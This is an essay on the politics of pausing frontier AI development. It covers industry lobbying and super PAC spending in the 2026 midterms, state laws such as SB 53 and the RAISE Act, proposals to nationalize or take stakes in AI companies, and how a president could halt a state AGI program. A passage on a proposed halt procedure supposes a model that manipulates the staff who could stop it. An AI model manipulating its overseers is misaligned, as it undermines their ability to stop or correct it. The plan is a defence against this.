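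On the other hand, a company's spending commitments don't shrink when its share price falls. A company that has promised to pay for chips and buildings into the 2030s needs its sales to keep growing, and a pause could threaten its survival when credit is short. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter and could get through a bad year. A laboratory that loses money, or a small cloud company that has borrowed to buy chips for one or two customers, might not. Such companies may turn to the government for help. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for loans to buy AI chips, then said after an outcry that the company was not seeking one.

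Falling prices also give the industry a better argument against a pause. Juniewicz finds that AI infrastructure is now the leading source of growth in American private investment. A president who ordered a pause in a weak market would risk being blamed for a recession, as the companies would certainly warn.

Falling prices probably make the lobby more desperate, and low prices probably weaken it only if they last for years, after lenders have written off their losses and staff have found other work. This is a guess, since the fall is only weeks old. In the meantime, the companies are unlikely to stop lobbying for lack of cash, because politics costs them so little.

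### Lobbying in Washington

According to its disclosure filings, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other technology company. It spent about $72 billion on capital projects that year, or about $2,800 for each dollar of lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025. OpenAI had spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024.

Nobody can give an exact total for spending on AI lobbying, because companies have to list the subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each. Meta, for example, also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and competition law. It is easier to count the companies that lobby on AI. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found 648 in 2024, up from 458 the year before. Many of them buy AI rather than build it, and some may have wanted more regulation.

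These sums are small for companies of this size. The companies may have little need to lobby because the government already favors them, or they may not think more lobbying would help. Either way, they could spend many times more if Congress seriously considered a pause, so the present totals are a poor guide to what they would spend then.

### The super PACs

Election spending is more visible. In the 2026 midterms, most of it came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave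 $25 million between them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says this money is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

Public First, the other network, wants stronger safeguards. Much of its support comes from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has stipulated that the nonprofit may not spend the company's donations on elections.

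The private AI industry is therefore divided, and one of its leading companies is paying for a campaign to regulate it. This is evidence against the view that the industry is a single lobby opposed to every restraint. But Public First campaigns for safeguards on AI development, not a halt to it, so the division doesn't mean that half of the industry would accept a pause.

All the AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Citation Needed's tracker, which *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) used. The four big technology companies invest about that much in an average hour. The tracker puts Leading the Future's share at $37.6 million, out of $80.8 million raised. The other super PACs spent about $41 million. Most of that probably came from Public First, so the side that wants more regulation seems to have spent at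 least as much on congressional races as the side that wants less. These totals don't include all of the industry's efforts. Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to disclose its donors, and Meta has its own super PACs for state elections.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
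| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Both networks cared most about the New York primary in June. Bores, a member of the state assembly, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. He was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money against in the whole cycle, so it evidently meant to make an example of him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

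Bores came second even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total on the primary, the most for any House primary of the cycle, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of the AI networks.

After June the industry became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The industry's side spent heavily in only one competitive race, in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her by more than four points. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money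 in politics was clearly not working.

These defeats may partly reflect a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, including some whom Public First supported, and they might have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger about data centers with helping the Democrats, which suggests that the industry's unpopularity mattered at least a little.

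A super PAC's victories can also be misleading. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which announced after the election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Giving to likely winners may still earn some gratitude, and White thinks that much of the crypto lobby's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it. If so, the AI lobby's influence would show in bills that legislators decide not to write, which election results can't measure.

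### State laws and the attempts to override them

Legislatures are a better place to look for the industry's influence, because lobbyists read every draft of bills that few voters follow. The main fights since 2024 have been over state laws.

The industry's first and clearest win was Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it. Newsom argued that it applied to models based on their size and ignored how risky their use was. Nancy Pelosi and several well-known AI researchers had also opposed it, so industry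 money alone doesn't explain the political cover he had. Still, one governor's decision was enough to give the companies the win after they had failed to persuade a majority of legislators.

In 2025 the industry tried to stop states from regulating AI altogether. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Meta, Google and their investors had good reason to want this moratorium. Forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, children's safety groups and musicians objected to it. After a last-minute compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed, the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, and failed.

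States then passed three laws aimed at the developers of frontier models.

- **California's SB 53**, which Newsom signed a year to the day after his veto, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
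- **Illinois's SB 315**, from July 2026, adds annual audits by independent firms from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require them.

These laws were defeats for the part of the industry that wanted no state rules, but the companies had a good deal of influence over their contents. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, drops SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The final RAISE Act cuts the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, from $10 million in the version the New York legislature passed. Hochul's amendments removed the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the only clause that could have kept a model off the market.

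Leading the Future's campaign against Bores doesn't seem to have deterred other states. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 the month after Bores lost his primary.

The industry has done better with the White House. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the effect depends on the courts and Congress. The order may discourage states that are short of money or lawyers from regulating AI. It did not stop Illinois, and New York has gone ahead with registering developers.

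The industry's heaviest defeats have come from voters. In November 2026 they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and few were thinking about AGI. A company that can't build in one county can usually build in another, so the measures raise the cost of computing power without limiting what anyone does with it. They do show that the promise of investment and jobs, which has protected many government programs, is not protecting this industry where it wants to build.

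None of these state laws or ballot measures orders a pause or lets an official order one. The three state laws are at the mild end of the range of restraints, which runs from reporting duties to a permanent ban. The companies have proposed limits on how capable AI may become, but these are voluntary. The evidence that the lobby can lose therefore comes from fights over paperwork, audits and building sites, and it doesn't show how the lobby would do if its main business were at stake.

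| | Industry's position | Outcome | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Mostly opposed | Vetoed | None |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Mostly in favor | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | None |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Divided | Law | Reporting only |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Leading the Future's backers opposed | Law, in weaker form | Reporting only |
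| Executive order against state laws (2025) | Mostly in favor | Signed | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Divided | Law | Reporting and audits |
| Data center measures (November 2026) | Opposed to limits | Lost 40 of 41 | Fewer building sites |

### How well money predicts who wins

A few fights over one industry can't show how much lobbying money matters. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors tried to measure its effect across many subjects.

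Earlier studies tended to pick famous battles, which are rarely typical. Baumgartner and his colleagues drew a random sample of organizations from federal lobbying reports and asked each which issue it had worked on most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about the resulting 98 issues, which ranged from obscure to well known, and followed each issue for up to four years under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", added up each side's resources (lobbying budgets, campaign donations, former officials on the payroll, members), and checked whether the side with more got what it wanted.

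The richer side had only a slight advantage. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success. About 60 percent of the campaigns to change a policy failed.

Part of the explanation is that a wealthy company often has poor allies and wealthy enemies, so the two sides' totals are closer than a list of the biggest spenders would suggest. In the midterms, for example, Anthropic's backing for Public First offset the donations of Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. The Senate's vote on the moratorium also fits, since the governors and attorneys general who opposed it had little money but a great deal of standing with senators.

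Existing policy is also hard to change, whoever wants to change it. Congress has little time, most proposals never get a vote, and defenders of the status quo need to win at only one stage. This helps explain why the AI industry lost so badly on the moratorium, where it was seeking the change, yet faces no federal limit on training.

Baumgartner and his colleagues didn't conclude that money has no influence. Existing policy already reflects who had power when governments made it, so wealthy groups often start with the rules they want and spend their money on keeping them. A study that tracks changes in policy will count many of those groups as having won nothing. American policy now lets companies train an AI model of any size without asking permission. A pause would have to overturn that policy, despite the usual odds against change and the industry's opposition.

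The sample also underrepresents issues like a pause in AI. It includes only issues that somebody was already lobbying on in Washington, so it leaves out ideas that never got that far because politicians thought them hopeless. And few of its 98 issues can have put as much money at risk as a pause would. In a typical dispute over a tax rule or a Medicare payment, both sides soon reach the point where another lobbyist adds nothing. An industry that invests $730 billion a year might find other uses for its money, such as threatening to move data centers abroad, hiring the officials who would draft a pause order, or warning every pension fund in the country what a pause would do to its savings.

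## Whether a state program would replace the private lobby or add to it

A country could easily have both a private AI lobby and a constituency created by a state program. Comparing the two as alternatives makes sense only if it would have one or the other. A company that wins a government contract doesn't stop lobbying, and it now has the contract to protect too. Whether a state program would replace the private lobby or add to it depends on the program's form, and American proposals come in four main forms.

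| Form | Who gains a stake in continuing | Who loses one | Does the private lobby survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, with a ban on private frontier work | The new agency, its staff and its suppliers | Founders and investors | Mostly not, apart from suppliers |
| State laboratory beside private companies | The laboratory's staff, suppliers and home state | Almost nobody | Yes |
| Contracts and subsidies | Universities, national laboratories and agencies that use the models | Researchers whose grants shrink | Yes, with new allies |
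| Government shares in the companies | The Treasury and anyone who gets the dividends | Existing shareholders, in part | Yes, with the public as a partner |

### A takeover with a ban on private work

If the government took over the leading laboratories and forbade anyone else to train frontier models, investors would no longer own anything that a pause could make less valuable. The venture capitalists who funded super PACs in 2026 could still do so, but would have little reason to.

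Suppliers would remain, since a chip maker can sell to either an agency or a company. They would probably sell less, because even a program that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak would spend less than a fifth of what the four big technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The suppliers that kept their orders would depend on a single budget and would want Congress to increase it.

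This form comes closest of the four to replacing the old lobby, but it is also the hardest to bring about. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, values a half stake in the largest AI companies at $7 trillion. Buying them outright would cost about $14 trillion, more than 40 percent of a year's GDP. That estimate covers more than the frontier laboratories, but investors have talked of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

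The alternative is to pay the owners nothing. Ackerman (2026) argues for this in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* and suggests using the Defense Production Act to do it. Confiscation would be cheap if it survived in court, but the Constitution requires compensation for property that the government takes. It would also give the owners more reason to fight than a paid takeover would.

The companies would resist a takeover at least as hard as a pause, because a pause would let them keep their existing models and customers. A government strong enough to take them over could therefore probably have ordered a pause instead. The exception is a takeover justified by national security. It might win approval even if a pause could not, because its supporters would include people who want to beat China and would never vote for a pause. But those people would then defend the new program.

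Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes state control of AI, whether through outright ownership or through shares and profit-sharing "partnerships". He argues that competition is how an economy discovers which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rely on broad taxes and generally applicable rules instead. Someone who wants restraint could accept much of this argument about innovation and still favor state control, since a takeover that made AI research stagnate would slow it without any order to pause. His point about officials choosing companies is a harder problem for advocates of restraint, because any private companies that survived would lobby to be chosen.

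The most detailed recent case for a takeover is *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026 by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. They argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, rivals' models are much alike, and open and Chinese competitors give away similar ones for free. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each in two. Research and product development would go to something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centers would become regulated public utilities with local or regional owners.

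Under this plan, the laboratories would stop competing to train ever larger models, and the government would limit training according to its cost and public benefit. The laboratories would give up the goal of replacing people with AGI and aim to make AI useful instead. The plan would end the work of two companies that are trying to build AGI and replace them with public agencies without that goal, so it would not really create a state AGI project.

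The plan doesn't ban private frontier work. Staff who disliked civil-service pay could leave for "any remaining private labs", if those labs could still afford to hire them. The plan is therefore between a full takeover and a state laboratory with private competitors.

### A state laboratory beside private companies

Schneier and Sanders (2026) had proposed such a laboratory two months earlier in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. They share Senator Bernie Sanders's worry about the power of a few technology owners but reject his plan for the government to take half of the companies' stock. They prefer an AI Public Option, in which federal or state governments would develop and run their own models through public institutions, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the article (2026). Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

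A public laboratory operating alongside private companies would add to the constituency for AI while removing almost none of it. The laboratory would have staff, a site, and members of Congress who wanted to keep both. It would buy chips from the same suppliers as the private companies. Those companies might lose some customers to a free public model, and may oppose the laboratory for that reason, but they would keep their investors, money and super PACs.

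The laboratory's defenders could also argue, with good reason, that if the government paused only its own work, the companies would continue and the country would lose its public alternative without becoming safer. A pause that covered everyone would have to overcome opposition from both the laboratory's defenders and the companies.

Critics doubt that the laboratory could compete. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI*, responding to a similar proposal from the columnist Ezra Klein, says government can't keep pace with the leading technology companies. If so, the laboratory would matter little to restraint, because stopping it would not stop any frontier work. It might still help by giving officials their own scientists who understood what the companies were doing.

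### Contracts, subsidies and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI-for-science program, works through existing companies, so it gives some idea of who gets involved in a federal AI program. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

The Genesis Mission's partners include most of the companies that a pause would affect. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia, along with cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the mission's consortium has grown from about 40 members in July to around 70.

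In a normal procurement program, the government pays the contractors. In this mission, much of the support comes from the companies, which have committed $2.5 billion, largely in computing power and access to their models. That sum equals about thirty hours of the capital spending that the four big technology companies plan for 2026, and the companies would hardly notice if the mission ended. In return, they get good relations with officials and a large number of scientists who learn to depend on their products.

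Those scientists are the new constituency. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions, with 20 federal agencies taking part. A $293 million funding round in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice the response to any comparable earlier call from the department. The submissions came from all 50 states, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October the department announced another $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. Within a year, the mission had the geographic spread that protected the space station in 1993, though with far less money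 and far fewer jobs.

It is less clear that these people would oppose a pause. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in a day. That work could continue during a pause with the models it already has. The researchers would have more to fear from a recall of a model they use or a cut to the mission's budget.

The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress refused. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress has not passed a final figure, and the department is running on the previous year's funding levels until December 11.

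The mission's director, Darío Gil, is pressing Congress for more money. "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress," he told Wilkinson before another visit to the Capitol. He has been giving committees demonstrations and technical help, and he describes the mission as a ten-year effort that can't reach its full scale unless Congress adopts it. Federal law limits what agencies may spend on lobbying campaigns, but it doesn't stop officials from making their case directly to Congress. Critics of a state program expect this kind of inside advocacy, though so far it has not secured the money Gil wants.

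Some of the resistance may come from other scientists. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Researchers who believe those reports, accurate or not, have a reason to want the mission kept small. They would oppose its budget, but not necessarily more capable AI.

Genesis has therefore added a modest group of defenders to a very large private lobby without removing any of its members. A program like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024 would add more, because its multiyear contracts would pay the AI companies directly. Contracts also give the government some leverage. As The Cairo Review points out, the laboratories need the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. Officials could threaten to withhold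 that help from a company that refused to pause. But the threat would probably work best on companies that earned much of their income from the government, and those companies would also lobby hardest to keep the program going.

### Government shares in the companies

The idea that the government should own part of the AI companies came largely from OpenAI, whose Sam Altman raised it with Trump in early 2025, according to Quartz (2026). In June 2026, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* revealed that officials were discussing it, and Trump praised it publicly. Much of the industry did not support it. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unreceptive, and Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed government stakes.

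At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of the company, and that the arrangement might extend to Anthropic, Google and Meta. A person familiar with the matter denied that the administration and Anthropic had discussed a stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Neither OpenAI nor the administration appears to have announced a deal since. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), one obstacle is that a deal with the AI laboratories would likely need a new act of Congress, whereas the government got its 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel in 2025 by converting grants under an existing law.

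A bill Senator Sanders introduced in June would take ten times as much, through a one-time tax requiring AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to hand over half their stock. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Sanders would have to introduce the bill again, and Trump could veto it.

The objection to both plans is that a government that shares in AI profits has a fiscal reason to avoid a pause. The fund in the Sanders bill would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for every American. If a pause cut the value of the shares by 30 percent, each person would lose about $300 a year, and the president who ordered it would have to explain why. OpenAI's offer would give the government a much smaller reason to avoid a pause. If the company were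 worth $1 trillion, the government's 5 percent would be worth $50 billion, and the same payout rate would give each person about $7 a year.

The fund's effect on public attitudes may matter more than its money. The journalist Hamilton Nolan argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that the fund would teach Americans to think about AI as investors rather than as citizens, and so weaken their will to deal with its other dangers. Polls and the data center votes suggest that the public's dislike is one of the industry's main political problems. A yearly check could reduce that dislike, which may be part of the fund's appeal to the companies. Tech Policy Press suggests that giving up a small share of equity could cost them less than punitive regulation or a breakup. Tom's Hardware points out that the 5 percent offer became public days after Washington delayed the release of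 OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor.

A participant in an online discussion, *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, calls the fiscal worry very weak, because the economy already depends on AI companies and because Norway has taken the move to clean energy seriously despite its huge oil fund. The first point is strong. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, so another 5 percent would not change its interests much. Norway is a less reassuring example. It has reduced its own oil use by encouraging electric cars, but it still earns income from selling oil and gas abroad.

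The same participant doubts that a pause would hurt the companies at all, since training ever larger models is what keeps them from making a profit. A pause could leave them unharmed for a year or two if every company stopped together, but their share prices would probably fall even as their costs did.

A deal over chip exports comes closer to testing the fiscal argument. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licenses, so the government took a share of the income from sales it had the power to forbid. That is what we would expect if the fiscal argument were right, but officials may have had other reasons to grant the licenses, and one deal can't show that the money decided it.

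Supporters of ownership reply that shares also bring votes. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the government would have equal representation on each company's board and could block decisions that hurt the public. His press release adds that Americans must be able to "slow it down". According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party and one seat for an expert in AI safety. The commission's duties would include public safety, but also the financial solvency of what it manages.

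With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one on its own. If a company's board had to approve each large training run, the government's directors could prevent a run by voting against it. Stopping a run that managers had already started would take a majority, so a tied vote would let it continue. The commission would also have to act company by company, and it would have no shares in a well-funded laboratory that trained frontier models but sold nothing.

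A stake of 5 percent would bring some of the fiscal interest and almost none of this control. The government also does not need shares to intervene. As the People's Policy Project (2026) observes, Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any of the company. Small stakes therefore offer little to someone whose main concern is restraint. Half ownership is harder to judge, because it would give the public both a real veto and a large income to protect.

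The private lobby would survive in either case. Existing shareholders would own less, but they could tell Congress that a pause would hurt every household. The Sanders bill would also make companies such as Google separate their AI businesses from the rest within 90 days. A separate AI company would have no advertising or retail profits to cover its costs during a pause, so it might lobby against one harder than its parent would have.

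### Buying the companies after a collapse

Schneier and Sanders propose waiting until the companies fail, which would solve the problem of price. It would also seem to solve the problem of the lobby, since shareholders would have little left to defend. When they wrote, Nvidia's stock was slumping and SpaceX's had dropped within weeks of its initial public offering. AI shares fell further in the autumn, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not failed.

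A collapse of the AI companies would weaken their owners but leave many other people with unpaid claims. Lenders, landlords, chip makers and electric utilities would want the government to honor the companies' contracts, and would probably welcome a takeover that kept the data centers busy. Schneier and Sanders rule out a golden parachute for executives and investors, but suppliers and construction workers would have a more sympathetic case. The government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 so that the company would keep making cars. A rescue of the AI companies would draw similar support from people who want the work to continue.

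The outcome also depends on which companies would fail. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large profits from other businesses and could survive a crash that ruined OpenAI and Anthropic. They could keep training models and hire the researchers who refused civil-service salaries. The private lobby would be smaller but might be more united against regulation. Anthropic has been the main corporate donor to the campaign for stronger safeguards, and a government agency could not make such donations.

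Buying the companies would also be hard to time, because they would be cheapest when investors had stopped believing that AI would deliver much, which is also when a pause would seem least necessary. If a model then turned out to be a dangerous advance, the surviving companies' shares and political strength would recover. Buying early could still be worthwhile, because the government would already control two laboratories by then. But it would have to resist selling them. It had sold the last of its General Motors shares by the end of 2013, once the company was healthy again.

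## The argument that one program gives one place to order a pause

Even a program with many defenders might be easy to stop if one official had the power to stop it. Several American companies now train frontier models, and each has its own managers, investors and data centers. If the government did all of this work in one program, the president could in theory halt it with one order. Some advocates of restraint favor a state AGI project because they think it would create a *single decision point*, a person or body whose order is enough to stop all the work in question.

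The argument needs four premises.

1. The program has one chain of command, and whoever heads it can tell it to stop.
2. The people in the program will obey.
3. No rival will take up the work.
4. The order will last.

The premises are about what would happen once the president had decided to order a pause, and don't address whether he or she would want to.

### How the government can halt its own program

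Without a vote, a president can tell the head of an agency to stop a program, and the agency head can tell the staff. If the program had its own data centers, the machines could be idle the same day.

The first legal difficulty with ordering a pause is the program's funding. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending that Congress has approved must ask Congress to agree, and can withhold the money for only 45 days of its session while it decides. The president can also delay spending for a few reasons, such as preparing for contingencies, but not because of disagreement with the program. The Trump administration has tested these limits, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court let it keep about $4 billion of foreign aid frozen while a lawsuit continued.

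A president could therefore stop a training run more easily than leave the program's budget unspent. The president could spend the money on something else that the appropriation allows, such as safety tests on existing models. Congress could make that difficult by requiring the program to continue. For years it has barred the Pentagon from spending money to cut its deployed land-based nuclear missiles below 400, and it could write a similar clause for AGI.

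People who lose money because of an order can also sue. In June 2025 a senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, told staff to stop canceling grants after two court rulings against the cancellations, according to ASCP's *NIH Memo Directs Staff To Pause Cancellations Of Medical Research Grants* (2025). In August the Supreme Court let NIH keep its cancellations in force while the case continued. The courts delayed the administration more than they stopped it. But a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if an order was meant to prevent a particular training run.

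If contractors did most of the work, the government would also need stop-work orders. The standard clause in federal contracts lets an official order a contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for 90 days. After that, the official must cancel the order, end the contract or get the contractor to agree to a longer stop. In January 2025 the State Department used these orders to halt most American foreign aid within days of Trump ordering a 90-day pause.

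Stopping contractors can be expensive, because a contractor that later resumes work can claim the costs of the delay. Suppose a program costs $100 billion a year, and 60 percent of this goes to leases, salaries and other costs that continue while the machines are idle. A 90-day stop would then cost about $15 billion and produce no new model. The contractor would make sure that members of Congress noticed the expense.

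A stop-work order covers only the work in the contract, so a company could go on training models for its other customers. Agencies also pay for research through flexible agreements called "other transactions". These need not include the standard stop-work clause, so officials would have to add one.

Last, Congress can refuse to fund the program, as it did with the Super Collider. It can do this by not renewing an annual appropriation, but an explicit ban on spending is harder because the president can veto the bill that contains it. Refusing money is also slow, because stopgap funding bills usually continue existing programs and money that Congress has approved for several years remains available. If the program were classified, only a few members would know enough about it to object.

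| Method | Who acts | Time needed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order | President, through an agency head | Hours or days | Spending laws, and lawsuits by those who lose money |
| Stop-work order | Contracting officials | Days | 90 days unless the contractor agrees to more; covers only contract work |
| Refusal of money | Congress | Months | Multiyear funding, stopgap bills and vetoes |

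The first premise is mostly true of a state program. The president could stop the work quickly but would need Congress's help to keep it stopped for more than a few months without legal trouble.

### A plan for stopping and restarting

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how a state project could prepare for a pause from the start. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

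Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run at once. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop it by pulling a cable. The instruction to halt would go through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people. The staff might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would reach the project's board and a senior White House or agency official within several more hours.

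The president could also order an immediate halt without anyone else's agreement. The project would keep its data centers off outside networks for security, so the president could not shut them down remotely and would have to go through the designated staff member. Even this very short chain of command would depend on someone at the site obeying the order.

Restarting would be much harder. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority over the project, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree before training could resume after a pause. A supermajority would also have to approve each major step in a model's development, including the start of training and the first use of the model inside the project. Before each vote, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse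 thinks nobody can yet write a watertight one for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause at some point, and she thinks its leaders should accept this.

The best feature of the plan is that one worried engineer could stop the machines, but the president could not restart them alone. The drawback is that a saboteur could stop them too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would limit the damage. Alternatively, staff could be allowed only to request a pause, and the safety teams would have to review the request quickly.

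Her plan depends on the board's independence. One of her models for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and President Trump fired one of them in June 2025. A president who could fire members of the AGI board could keep replacing them until enough were willing to resume training.

Hastings-Woodhouse also gives a reason why one project might pause more readily than several companies. Companies have promised to stop if their models reach certain danger thresholds, but competition gives them an incentive to weaken those promises. Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer got ahead. A single project could apply one set of thresholds without pressure from domestic competitors, though it would still face pressure from China. She recommends that after pausing, the United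 States tell China it has stopped, ideally share verifiable evidence of the danger, and start negotiating a treaty.

### Nixon's order on biological weapons

The US government has no AGI project on which to test the second premise, but presidents have ordered other dangerous government work to stop. In 1969, President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program.

The United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a test of nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and members of Congress began asking about biological weapons too. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested a review in the spring of 1969, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, organized it.

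The people Kissinger consulted included Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist he ran into at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing these weapons. He argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for germs and strong reason to keep a cheap means of mass killing away from poorer countries. Laird and the president's science advisers also favored ending the program, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to use such weapons. The Nixon Foundation says the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary, but it doesn't mention the Chiefs' objections.

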